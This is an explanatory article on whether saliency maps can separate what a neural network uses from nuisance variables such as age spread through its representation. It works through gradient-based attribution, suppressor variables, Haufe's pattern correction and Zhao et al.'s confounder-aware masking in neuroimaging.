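# Can saliency maps isolate what a model uses when a nuisance variable is spread through its representation?

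## Saliency maps, nuisance variables and the meaning of "distributed"

A saliency map scores each element of a neural network's input by how strongly the network's output depends on it. An element may be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a text, or a voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) in a brain scan. The scores can be displayed over the input as a heat map, with high scores in bright colours. Researchers in medical imaging often train a network to tell patients from healthy people, then interpret the bright regions as those the disease affects.

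Suppose a network separates patients from healthy controls on brain scans, and the patients are a few years older on average. The saliency map is bright around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities deep in the brain. But ventricles also enlarge with age in healthy people. The bright patch could therefore mean that the network detects enlargement caused by the disease, or that it roughly estimates age and leans towards "patient" when the brain is old. Zhao, Adeli and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in patients with HIV, in *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets*. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review of the field, identifies age as a frequent source of the same problem in research on neurodegeneration.

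The diagnosis is the target, the variable the network learns to predict. Age is a nuisance variable because it affects the scan but the investigator doesn't want to study it. What goes into a saliency map helps explain why the map leaves the matter open.

### How attribution methods compute a map

An attribution method is any procedure that produces these scores. The oldest of the common ones for image networks is the gradient map. Call the network's score for "patient" s and the intensity of voxel v in the scan x_v. The map's value at that voxel is

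|∂s/∂x_v|

the size of the change in the score per unit of a very small change in the voxel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it from the linear case. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network's score isn't a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives. One backward pass through the network yields all of them. Simonyan and colleagues expected that pixels with large derivatives would lie on the object in the photograph. That is a hope about photographs and objects, and the definition doesn't contain it.

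A derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a voxel, not how much the voxel contributes to it. Input times gradient multiplies the derivative by the voxel's value, x_v · ∂s/∂x_v. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this product approximates how much the score would fall if the voxel's value were set to zero. In a linear model, the product is exactly the voxel's term in the sum. An input whose value is already zero always gets a product of zero, so if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background never shows up in the map, however much the classification depends on it.

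Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient map gives x no importance at all, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ (for photographs, usually a black image), moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient on the way:

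(x_v − x′_v) × (average of ∂s/∂x_v along the line from x′ to x)

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

*SmoothGrad* addresses a different defect, the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the speckle appears because the derivative changes sharply between images that look identical to people. They add random noise to the image many times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps.

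*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. The basic rule divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to each one's contribution (its activation times the connecting weight). The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the output. LRP has several variants that treat small or negative contributions differently. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic rule gives the same scores as input times gradient when the network's activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

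*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a channel, a coarse grid that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because the fully connected layers after it lose the spatial arrangement. It averages the gradient of the score over each channel's grid to get one weight per channel, sums the weighted channels, and sets negative values to zero. Software then stretches the resulting grid, perhaps 14 × 14 cells, to the size of the image. The map is easier to look at than a speckled gradient map, but much less precise about location.

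These methods all use a trained network, one input and, in some cases, a baseline or some noise. They do not use the patients' ages. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that attribution methods, with few exceptions, ignore the distribution and causal structure of the training data, and that nobody can say what role a feature plays without knowing these.

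### Confounders and suppressors

A nuisance variable can be related to the target in two quite different ways. The difference is easiest to see in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, like those in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). One example is a diagram with three boxes, for age, diagnosis and ventricle size.

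When age is a confounder, arrows run from age to both ventricle size and diagnosis, so ventricle size predicts the diagnosis even if the disease doesn't affect the ventricles. Strictly, the arrow to diagnosis means that age is a cause of the disease. But a study that recruits older patients and younger controls produces the same association without that cause, so "confounder" here means any nuisance variable that is statistically associated with the target in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes associations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. A network can exploit either kind as a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the target in the training data but not where the association is absent.

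If the investigator instead recruits patients and controls of the same ages, the arrow from age to diagnosis disappears, and with it the confounding. Age still affects the ventricles, and if the disease does too, arrows from both age and diagnosis point to them. Wide ventricles may then be due to disease or just to age. Suppose another part of the scan, such as a stretch of cortex that the disease spares, thins with age and with nothing else. That cortex is useless for predicting the diagnosis by itself, but a network that compares it with the ventricles can detect whether they are wide *for that age*, and will classify better. The spared cortex is then a suppressor, an input feature unrelated to the target that a model uses to subtract noise from informative features. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather can play this role in ordinary photographs.

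Matching the groups on age, the standard precaution, removes one reason a saliency map might highlight the wrong place, but leaves another. The map doesn't show which reason applies. Wilming and colleagues make the same point about attribution methods in practice, which do not distinguish a confounder from a suppressor.

### Encoded and used

A network's internal features are the numbers it computes between the input and the score, such as the activations of its units. The network *encodes* a variable if someone can recover the variable from these features. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the variable from the internal features, for instance whether the person in the scanner is over sixty. The network *uses* a variable if changing the variable changes the prediction.

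A model can encode a variable without using it. A unit's activation may rise steadily with age across everyone in a study while later layers give that unit no weight. A probe would then detect age even though the score doesn't depend on it. This is plausible because a network trained on one task computes many things the task doesn't require. A probe that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. The probe may be too simple, or the variable may be mixed with others in a way the probe can't separate, and a mixed variable can still affect the score.

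"Used" is also ambiguous, as suppressor variables show. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model corrects for it, essentially by subtracting the normal pressure for the patient's age from the patient's actual pressure. The model uses age in the sense that changing the recorded age while keeping the pressure fixed changes the prediction. Yet it gives the same prediction for two healthy people aged thirty and seventy if each has the normal pressure for their age, because it uses age to keep its output from varying with age. A hospital worried about discrimination against older patients would want to know whether the model uses age only for this correction or makes predictions that vary with age across patients, and a high saliency score for age is compatible with either. Below, a model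 "uses" a variable if changing the variable's trace in the input or internal features changes the prediction. Whether the model's output still varies with age among real people is a separate question.

### Three senses of "distributed"

People who worry about nuisance variables such as age or brightness in saliency maps often say that the network's information about them is "distributed". This can mean that the information is spread across the input, across the internal features of one layer, or across successive layers.

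*Across the input.* Head size shifts the edge of nearly every structure in a scan. Brightness alters every voxel. Neither has a place of its own, so there is no region for a map to point at. Some arithmetic shows how badly a gradient map can do here. Add the same small amount c to every voxel, and the score changes by roughly

c × Σ_v ∂s/∂x_v

which is the *sum* of the derivatives, signs included. The map shows their absolute values one by one. Imagine an image of four voxels. If the derivatives are +1, −1, +1 and −1, they cancel: the network is blind to overall brightness, and its map is bright everywhere. If they are all +0.25, the map is four times fainter, and this network does respond to brightness. A scan of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels has 262,144 of them, so a strong dependence on brightness can hide in derivatives far too small to notice beside a few large ones at the ventricles.

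A nuisance variable such as age can be distributed across the internal features of one layer. Five hundred units may each follow age weakly, each with its own noise. Averaging them largely cancels the noise and gives a clear measure of age. No single unit is an "age unit", and deleting any one of them changes next to nothing. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn against overlooking this by assuming that one neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task.

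A nuisance variable can be distributed across layers. For example, a probe may recover the scanner's brightness setting from a network's second layer, its tenth, and the last one before the output, in which case the information persists through the network. The information may also be lost early, if the network rescales its activations in a way that removes their overall level.

A nuisance variable can be spread across the input, across the units of a layer, or across layers, and none of these implies another. Brightness covers the whole input, yet a single unit that computes the mean intensity can encode all of it. A hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray takes up a few dozen pixels, but it may alter the activity of hundreds of units because later units combine the outputs of earlier ones. A variable spread widely within one layer may not persist, since half the units can encode brightness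 and the next layer can subtract it. Conversely, one unit in each of ten layers is enough to pass the tag's information through all ten, so a variable can be spread across layers without being spread within any of them.

Masking one region of a scan won't remove brightness, and silencing one unit won't remove an age signal shared by five hundred. Removing a nuisance variable from one layer's features also doesn't show that the layers below were free of it. In all these cases, "distributed" describes where the network *encodes* the variable, and a variable can be encoded throughout a network without affecting its score.

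### Two things to want from a map

Some people want a saliency map to show faithfully what a model depends on. A developer checking for shortcuts wants this, as does a regulator who asks whether a hiring model responds to sex or race. Others want to know where in the input the information about the target lies. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the contrast with clinical examples. A surgeon deciding where to cut has to know which tissue serves a given function. An engineer building a device to help a paralysed patient communicate needs an accurate reading of the patient's brain state, but doesn't need to know where the signal comes from.

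Even a faithful map of the model may not help the surgeon. If the model uses a suppressor, the map has to mark it because the output depends on it, even though the marked location contains no information about the target. A proof for linear models shows that a feature can have a nonzero weight without containing any information about the target.

A saliency map can also mislead about the regions it leaves dark. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, point out that a classifier for Alzheimer's disease may need only a few regions, for instance in the medial temporal lobe, to reach its best performance. The regions left dark on its map may be just as diseased as the highlighted ones.

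The ventricles of the older patients are harder to classify than either. If the network depends on them, a map that highlights them is faithful. They also carry information about the target in the statistical sense used by Wilming and colleagues, who count a feature as important only if it is associated with the target, because wide ventricles predict the diagnosis in that sample. The map could meet both demands and still mislead a neurologist who wants to know what the disease does to the brain, because it may show the effects of ageing instead.

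## What the mathematics of linear models shows

A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its gradient map is the list of weights. If this map still misleads people about where the signal is, the cause can't be the complexity of deep networks.

Neuroscientists have fitted a great many of these models. They call a model a decoder if it predicts something about a person from brain recordings, such as a diagnosis or which hand the person is about to move. A common habit is to read a decoder's large weights as the places where the brain carries the relevant signal. Haufe and colleagues, in their neuroimaging paper, needed only two sensors to show that this is a mistake. The first sensor picks up the signal of interest s together with a nuisance n, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the heartbeat. (From here on, s is the target itself, not the network's score.)

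x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size even though the second sensor, a pure suppressor, contains nothing about s.

The sensor with no class information can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, and the second channel alone correlates with the class label at only 0.04. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. The second channel varies much less than the first, so the classifier has to scale it up to cancel the noise the two channels share. The same thing happens with moments in time. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may compare activity after the stimulus with activity before it, and so give large weights to moments when the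 brain had nothing to respond to yet.

### From weights back to the pattern

Suppose that M channels record x = a·s + noise, where the noise is uncorrelated with s and all variables have mean zero. The vector a is the activation pattern. Its entry for a channel gives the strength and sign with which s appears there, which is what the surgeon in the earlier example wants to know. A decoder runs in the opposite direction, from recordings to signal. Least squares picks the weights w that minimise the mean squared error

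E(wᵀx − s)² = wᵀΣw − 2wᵀCov(x, s) + Var(s)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = Cov(x, s). Because the noise is uncorrelated with s, Cov(x, s) is just a times the variance of s. So

w ∝ Σ⁻¹a  and  Σw ∝ a

Multiplying the pattern by Σ⁻¹ gives the weights, where Σ is the covariance of the recorded channels and reflects every source of variation in them, including the heartbeat. If the channels were uncorrelated, a channel without signal would get no weight. Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real brain recordings are almost always correlated.

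Their correction, the second formula, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix Σ to recover the pattern. With two sensors, and s and n each of variance 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly assigns zero to the second sensor.

The theorem covers any linear decoder, however it was fitted. The recordings can be written in exactly one way as a pattern times the decoder's output ŝ, plus a remainder uncorrelated with ŝ. That pattern is Σw divided by the variance of ŝ, where Σ is the covariance of the recordings and w is the decoder's weight vector. The pattern describes the decoder's output, so if the decoder is poor and ŝ contains noise, channels that contain only noise also have nonzero values in the pattern.

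For a least-squares decoder, the corrected map Σw equals Cov(x, s), the covariance of each channel with the target. Anyone can compute this one channel at a time without fitting a decoder, so the corrected map describes only the data, which limits its use as a saliency map.

### A nuisance spread over a hundred channels

Two sensors make the problem easy to see, because the suppressor's weight is large. A made-up example shows what changes when the nuisance is distributed across the input. Let

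x = a·s + b·n + noise,  a = (1, 0, …, 0),  b = (1, 1, …, 1)

so that only the first channel carries the signal and all M channels carry the nuisance equally, as pixels do with overall brightness. Let s and n be independent with variance 1, and give each channel its own noise of variance 0.1. Inverting the covariance matrix gives

w ∝ a − b/(0.1 + M)

The decoder subtracts almost exactly the average of all the channels from the first channel. This makes sense because the separate noises cancel in the average, leaving a good estimate of n.

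With four channels, the weights are proportional to (0.756, −0.244, −0.244, −0.244), and the last three are large enough to notice. With a hundred channels, the first weight is 0.990 and each of the others is −0.010, about 1% of the peak. A threshold at 2% of the peak, far lower than most people would choose, removes all 99 and leaves only the channel that contains the signal.

The thresholded map describes the decoder badly, even though it looks ideal. Someone looking at it would conclude that the decoder uses only channel 1, but the 99 deleted channels hold half of the total absolute weight. With them, the output's squared correlation with s (R²) is about 0.91. Without them, it is 0.48, because channel 1 alone can't separate s from n.

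A penalty that forces most weights to zero doesn't help because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, sparse weights can still include suppressors. In this example, sparsity makes the suppressor more conspicuous. A decoder limited to two channels would keep the first and any one of the other 99. Its R² would be 0.84, and the second channel would get 91% as much weight as the first.

### Simulations and real recordings

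How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly noise correlates across channels. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. They put the signal in the upper left and lower left corners, a strong distractor in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise everywhere, so that the signal made up a tenth of the mixture. Across 100 such datasets, the weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated with the true pattern at 0.44. A penalty that kept the weights sparse raised this to 0.65, one that kept them small raised it to 0.76, and the corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, were stable enough across repetitions that they would have passed a significance test.

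Nobody knows the true pattern in real recordings, but we can partly check an estimate by testing whether it is physically plausible. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the scalp recording of a resting man and measured how well a single electrical source in the brain could account for each rhythm's pattern map and weight map. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights. The largest weights lay over the middle of the head even for rhythms that came from the back.

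Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* that the published examples were special cases with weak signals. They took a resting recording from electrodes implanted in a patient with epilepsy, made up times for two kinds of event, and added an artificial response to one kind. They varied the strength of the response and the number of channels that received it, from 2 to all 38. In both linear models they tried, uninformative channels ranked above informative ones only when the signal was weak, and these uninformative channels seldom ranked in the top ten.

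This is somewhat reassuring about isolated bright spots, but less so about a distributed nuisance. Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted the average of all channels from each one, a standard step that removes any nuisance reaching every channel equally. Their measures also count individual channels with high ranks. By one measure, the hundred-channel decoder above would have no false positives, since its only informative channel ranks first. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda add that it isn't straightforward to tell which of their simulated conditions a real study resembles.

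### What attribution methods do with a suppressor

Attribution methods might do better than raw weights. Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that many of these methods produce for a two-feature problem. The first feature contains the target plus noise, and the second contains only noise. The two noises have correlation c and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The best classifier gives the second feature the weight w₂ = −c(σ₁/σ₂)w₁, which is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. The table lists each method's score for the second feature, which is called a suppressor.

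| Method | How it scores a feature | Score for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of the feature | w₂ |
| Input times gradient, basic LRP | Weight times value | w₂x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients | Weight times distance from the baseline | w₂(x₂ − x₂′) |
| LIME | Weight in a simple model fitted to the outputs for altered copies of the input | roughly proportional to w₂ |
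| SHAP, usual form | Average effect of adding the feature to every subset of the others, as if features were independent | w₂x₂ |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature across the data | 2w₂²σ₂² |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | 0 |
| FIRM | How much the average output varies with the feature | 0 |

(For Integrated Gradients, Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs, which a linear model can't produce. The table has the corrected one, and their conclusion stands.)

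Every score above the last two rows is nonzero because w₂ is nonzero. The pattern and FIRM give zero because they use the data as well as the model. Real inputs with a high x₂ get the same average output as those with a low x₂, since the classifier cancels the noise. Using the data doesn't guarantee a score of zero, however, since a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

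Pixel flipping, a popular test of saliency maps, has the same flaw. It removes the features that a map marks as important and checks whether the model's performance drops. Removing the suppressor lowers performance, so a map that highlights the suppressor passes the test.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) measured the size of the effect on the 8 × 8 grid described above. The study trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths and scored each method by how reliably it ranked pixels with signal above pixels without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance did not rise above about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost always right. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The pattern, FIRM and two pattern-based methods for neural networks came close to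 1. LRP and permutation importance assigned less importance to the corner that held only signal than to the corner that held only the distractor.

The benchmark favored the winning methods. It counts a pixel as important if the pixel covaries with the class, and the pattern measures covariance with the model's output, so the pattern is almost certain to do well when the classifier is good. How far the other methods fell short on such a simple problem is more informative.

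Kindermans and colleagues developed the two pattern-based network methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. PatternNet estimates an activation pattern for each unit from the training data and passes these patterns back through the network in place of the weights. PatternAttribution passes back the product of weight and pattern, so a suppressor with a pattern of zero receives zero attribution. In the benchmark, both methods' maps for single images looked much like their average maps and barely resembled the images themselves. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps. That would be a serious weakness for photographs, where the object may be in a different place each time.

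More recent work extends the idea to nonlinear models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe and colleagues, 2026) cites PatternGAM, for models that add up one curve per feature, and PatternLocal, which produces explanations for individual inputs. It reports that the methods show gains on nonlinear benchmarks and reject suppressors under well-defined conditions. No general formula like Σw exists for an arbitrary network.

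### Is a map that credits a suppressor wrong?

Someone who uses gradient maps can fairly answer that there is nothing to correct, because the model does depend on the suppressor. Deleting the 99 channels reduces R² by almost half. If another hospital adopted the hundred-channel decoder, and its equipment let the heartbeat into channel 1 but not the others, the predictions would be just as poor as if those channels had been deleted. An engineer who had seen the raw weights could have anticipated this. The corrected map is blank at exactly these channels, and for a least-squares decoder it would be the same even if nobody had built the decoder. On this view, the gradient map correctly shows what the model depends on, and the reader is mistaken to take it as a map of where the information lies.

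In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) similarly explain that a weight reflects a predictor's contribution in the context of the rest of the model and is a poor indicator of its predictive power alone. A sparse decoder may also give a weight of zero to one of two voxels that carry the same signal. To locate information, they recommend training a separate decoder on each small region and interpreting the decoders' accuracy instead of their weights.

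Haufe and colleagues propose a stricter standard, the statistical association property. A method has this property if a significant nonzero score for a feature always means that the feature is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LRP, SHAP and LIME all lack it. The case for requiring it is based on how people use saliency maps. Wilming and colleagues observe that when a map highlights a brain region for a disease classifier, people typically discuss that region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. A radiologist who sees high scores on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a good model. Because a suppressor's role can be stable, its high scores may recur across studies and look like a replicated finding.

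Whether a saliency map is faithful in crediting nuisance channels also depends on which changes to the input one has in mind. A gradient describes what happens when one channel changes and the others stay fixed. In the hundred-channel data, the nuisance never changes one channel alone. When n rises by one unit, all the channels rise together and the decoder's output changes by less than 0.001, compared with 0.91 for a one-unit rise in s. Like the model that corrects blood pressure for age, the decoder is almost insensitive to the nuisance as it occurs in the data, even though half of its absolute weight is on channels that carry nothing else useful.

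For nonlinear models, attribution scores describe even the model less well than they appear to. Take a model with a single input and a baseline of zero. Any method with the completeness property of Integrated Gradients must give that input the score f(x) − f(0), whatever the curve does in between. The score can therefore be large and positive whether the curve is rising, flat or falling at x. Some complete methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, are also linear, which means that their scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores for the individual models. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves more generally that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, methods that are complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing on questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether its output would rise if a feature increased.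 The paper recommends stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on suitably altered inputs.

The association criterion also has gaps, because it is applied to one feature at a time. Suppose the target is whether two random black-or-white pixels differ. Neither pixel alone is associated with the target, so both would be classified as unimportant, although together they determine the answer. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in image recognition the information may lie in such dependencies. They also call the criterion only a necessary condition, and grant that maps of a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging.

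The defenders are right about what a gradient means, at least in the linear case, but the critics are right that readers of disease maps mostly want something else. Showing the weights and the pattern side by side would serve both groups. A channel with a clear weight and no pattern is a suppressor, while one with a pattern and no weight carries information that the model didn't need. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that have both a clear weight and a pattern, but this would discard the suppressors, which the engineer at the second hospital needed to know about.

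### Confounding survives the correction

So far s and n have been independent, as when a study matches patients and controls on age. Now let them correlate at ρ, as they would if the patients were older. The covariance of the channels with the target becomes

Cov(x, s) = a + ρb

and the corrected map shows the nuisance wherever it occurs. In the hundred-channel example with ρ = 0.3, the first channel gets 1.3 and each of the other 99 gets 0.3, or 23% of the peak. The association criterion has no objection, because all 99 channels really do help to predict the target in these data. Haufe and colleagues say plainly that their method can't disentangle correlated processes, and that analysing the data can't reveal whether a correlation comes from the brain or from the design of the study.

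The raw weights hardly change. Each of the other 99 channels still has a negative weight about 1% the size of the peak, because channel 1 contains a strong signal and the decoder does best by subtracting n from it. With s held fixed, a unit of n moves the output by only 0.03. A decoder for data in which channel 1 carries no signal can only predict s from n, and a unit of n moves its output by 0.30, ten times as much. The covariance map shows 0.3 at channels 2 to 100 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a model that mostly subtracts the confounder from one that relies on it alone.

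If someone has measured n, the linear case has a simple solution. Subtracting ρn, the part of s that n predicts, and taking the covariance of each channel with the remainder gives (1 − ρ²)a. At ρ = 0.3, this is 0.91 at the first channel and zero everywhere else. As ρ approaches 1, the map approaches zero, because hardly anyone's disease value then differs much from what the nuisance predicts. The calculation needs each person's value of n, such as their age, which neither the weights nor the covariance matrix of the scans contains.

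## Removing confounded internal features from the gradient

If investigators know each person's age, they can try to do for a deep network what subtracting ρn did for the linear map. Zhao and colleagues attempted this in 2019 with the HIV patients whose bright ventricles might reflect either infection or age. They looked for age in the network's internal features rather than correcting the voxels. Voxel intensities aren't comparable between people, because the same position may hold fluid in one person and tissue in another. The group has since moved on to other methods, but this one is worth studying because it depends on some features being free of the nuisance.

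### Partial back-propagation

The method takes a network that can already tell patients from controls and splits it in two. The encoder consists of the convolutional layers and turns a scan into M internal features, f_1 to f_M. The predictor consists of the fully connected layers and turns those features into the score s. (Here s is the network's output again, not the target as in the linear examples.)

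For each feature separately, Zhao and colleagues fit a regression across all the training scans:

f_j = β0 + β1·s + β2·z

where z is the nuisance variable, such as age. If a t-test finds that β2 differs from zero at p < 0.05, they call the feature confounded. With several nuisance variables, each gets its own term, and one significant term is enough. Including s makes sense because the patients are older. A feature that responds only to the disease will correlate with age across the whole sample, and the regression should attribute that correlation to s.

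The next step uses the chain rule. A voxel x_v can affect the score only through the features, so its derivative is a sum over them:

∂s/∂x_v = Σ_j (∂s/∂f_j) · (∂f_j/∂x_v)

Each term multiplies the feature's effect on the score by the voxel's effect on the feature. The method then deletes the terms that belong to confounded features:

Σ_j b_j · (∂s/∂f_j) · (∂f_j/∂x_v)

with b_j = 0 for a confounded feature and 1 for any other. Zhao and colleagues call this partial back-propagation.

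Standard software computes the full gradient, so the method inserts a dummy layer between the encoder and the predictor. This layer passes the unconfounded features through unchanged and replaces each confounded feature with a constant equal to its value for that scan. The score stays the same, but the constants have zero derivative, so ordinary back-propagation gives the partial sum. Because the constants differ between scans, each person needs their own version of the layer. The group map is the average of everyone's maps.

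Masking does not retrain the network, which still uses the confounded features. The masked map therefore does not faithfully show what the model uses, and is meant for readers who want to know where the disease is. Masking can also make a voxel brighter. If the gradient terms from a confounded and an unconfounded feature have opposite signs at a voxel, they may nearly cancel, and removing the confounded term leaves the other.

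### The three experiments of 2019

The first test used artificial images with a known answer. Each 32 × 32 image contained four bell-shaped blobs, one per quadrant. The blobs were 2 to 6 pixels wide in one group of 512 images and 4 to 8 pixels wide in the other. Because the ranges overlap, no single blob always identifies the group. If the widths vary independently, a network that uses two blobs can classify at most 87.5% of images correctly, while one that uses all four can reach 97%. The trained network's average saliency map highlighted all four blobs.

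Zhao and colleagues then treated the widths of two diagonally opposite blobs as confounders and tested the network's 32 features. The test flagged every feature from those two quadrants, along with several false positives from the other two. The masked map showed only the two blobs that were supposed to remain.

This confirms that the procedure works when the nuisance occupies a separate location. The nuisance covered half the image, but a convolutional encoder computes each feature from one patch, so the features were separated by quadrant, as the image was. The effects of age on a brain scan are not so neatly separated.

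The HIV experiment used scans of 223 controls, aged 45 on average, and 122 patients, aged 51 on average. The network distinguished the groups with 73% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The test flagged 804 of its 4,096 features as related to age, whereas a 5% test would flag about 205 by chance if none were. Masking the flagged features dimmed the map at the back of the ventricles, as expected if the brightness there partly reflected age. But nobody knows the true map for HIV, and Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often suspect the infection of accelerating brain ageing. If it does, some of the ventricular enlargement could be an effect of HIV that the masking removed from the map.

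The third network classified the sex of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21, with 89.5% accuracy. The boys and girls did not differ significantly in age, but the girls were further into puberty, so pubertal stage was the confounder. In the masked map, the sex difference appeared mainly in the temporal lobe. Masking had removed saliency mostly from frontal and inferior parietal regions. It also dimmed the caudate, a deep brain structure that other studies have often found to be proportionately larger in females across different ages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that puberty may contribute to this finding, but the masking may equally have removed a real sex difference.

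### Analysis: what if no feature is free of the nuisance?

The experiments don't test the assumption that some features are clean, but simple arithmetic on made-up networks can show what happens when it fails.

If every feature varies at least slightly with age and the study is large enough to detect this, every b_j is zero and the map is blank. This would happen whether the network was only estimating age or was detecting the disease very well using features that also vary slightly with age.

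Whether this happens depends partly on how the network divides information among its features. Imagine one with a disease feature d, which is unrelated to age, and an age feature g. Its score is simply d. The test flags g and keeps d, so the map is correct. Now rotate the two features by 45 degrees:

f_1 = (d + g)/√2,  f_2 = (d − g)/√2

and let the predictor compute (f_1 + f_2)/√2, which is d again. Every scan gets the same score as before and the same full gradient map. But with the score held fixed, both new features vary with age, so the test flags both and the masked map is blank, for a network that doesn't use age at all.

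Something similar would happen to a network that uses the spared cortex as a suppressor. Its ventricle feature and its cortex feature both vary with age, so the test would flag both and blank out the map, even if the network corrects for age perfectly.

The units of real networks may not be as arbitrary as the rotation example implies. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. They pointed out that the next layer can undo the rotation and leave the network's function intact, but the number of distinct visual concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80%. A possible reason, given in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that applying an activation function to each unit separately encourages concepts to line up with units, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Partially canonical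 axes in large language model representations* (2026) cites evidence that the units of convolutional networks are close to the best possible alignment, and closer than those of language models.

That partly supports testing features one at a time, but the concepts in *Network Dissection* were ones such as objects, materials and textures, and age in a brain scan may behave differently. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) also found in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that networks trained from different random starting points don't learn the same units, even when the networks are very wide. Two equally accurate HIV classifiers could therefore divide age among their features differently and produce different masked maps. Training several networks and comparing their maps would show how much this matters.

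### Weak traces and large samples

A blank map at least alerts the reader that something is wrong. When the nuisance is spread thinly, the map can look fine. Suppose 400 features each correlate with age at only 0.05 and otherwise contain independent noise. Together they explain half the variance in age:

R² = 400·0.05² / (1 − 0.05² + 400·0.05²) ≈ 0.50

With 345 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be significant. Sampling error will push about 15% of these features, roughly 60, above that threshold, and the test will classify the other 340 as unconfounded. Together, those 340 still explain 46% of the variance in age, so someone could use them to predict age with a correlation of almost 0.7.

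The features of the HIV classifier do seem to contain a great deal of age information. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, used the same scans and an encoder that also had 4,096 features. They trained a separate network to predict age from the features of an ordinary HIV classifier, and for healthy people outside its training data the predictions correlated with true age at 0.95. A few strong features could be enough to produce this correlation, so it doesn't show how the information is distributed among them. Predicting age from only the 3,292 features that passed the test in 2019 would have been informative, but the 2019 study did not do this.

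The test flags more features as the sample grows, because a p-value depends on the number of people as well as on how strongly a feature follows age. *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain* (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 8,144 people. In a sample that size, a correlation of about 0.022 is significant, so the test would flag more than 99% of the 400 features for removal. The same network would keep most of them in a small study. The sample size in the HIV experiment is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether they ran the regressions on the 345 original scans or on the 2,048 shifted and rotated copies they used for training. Treating copies of one brain as different people would make the p-values too small.

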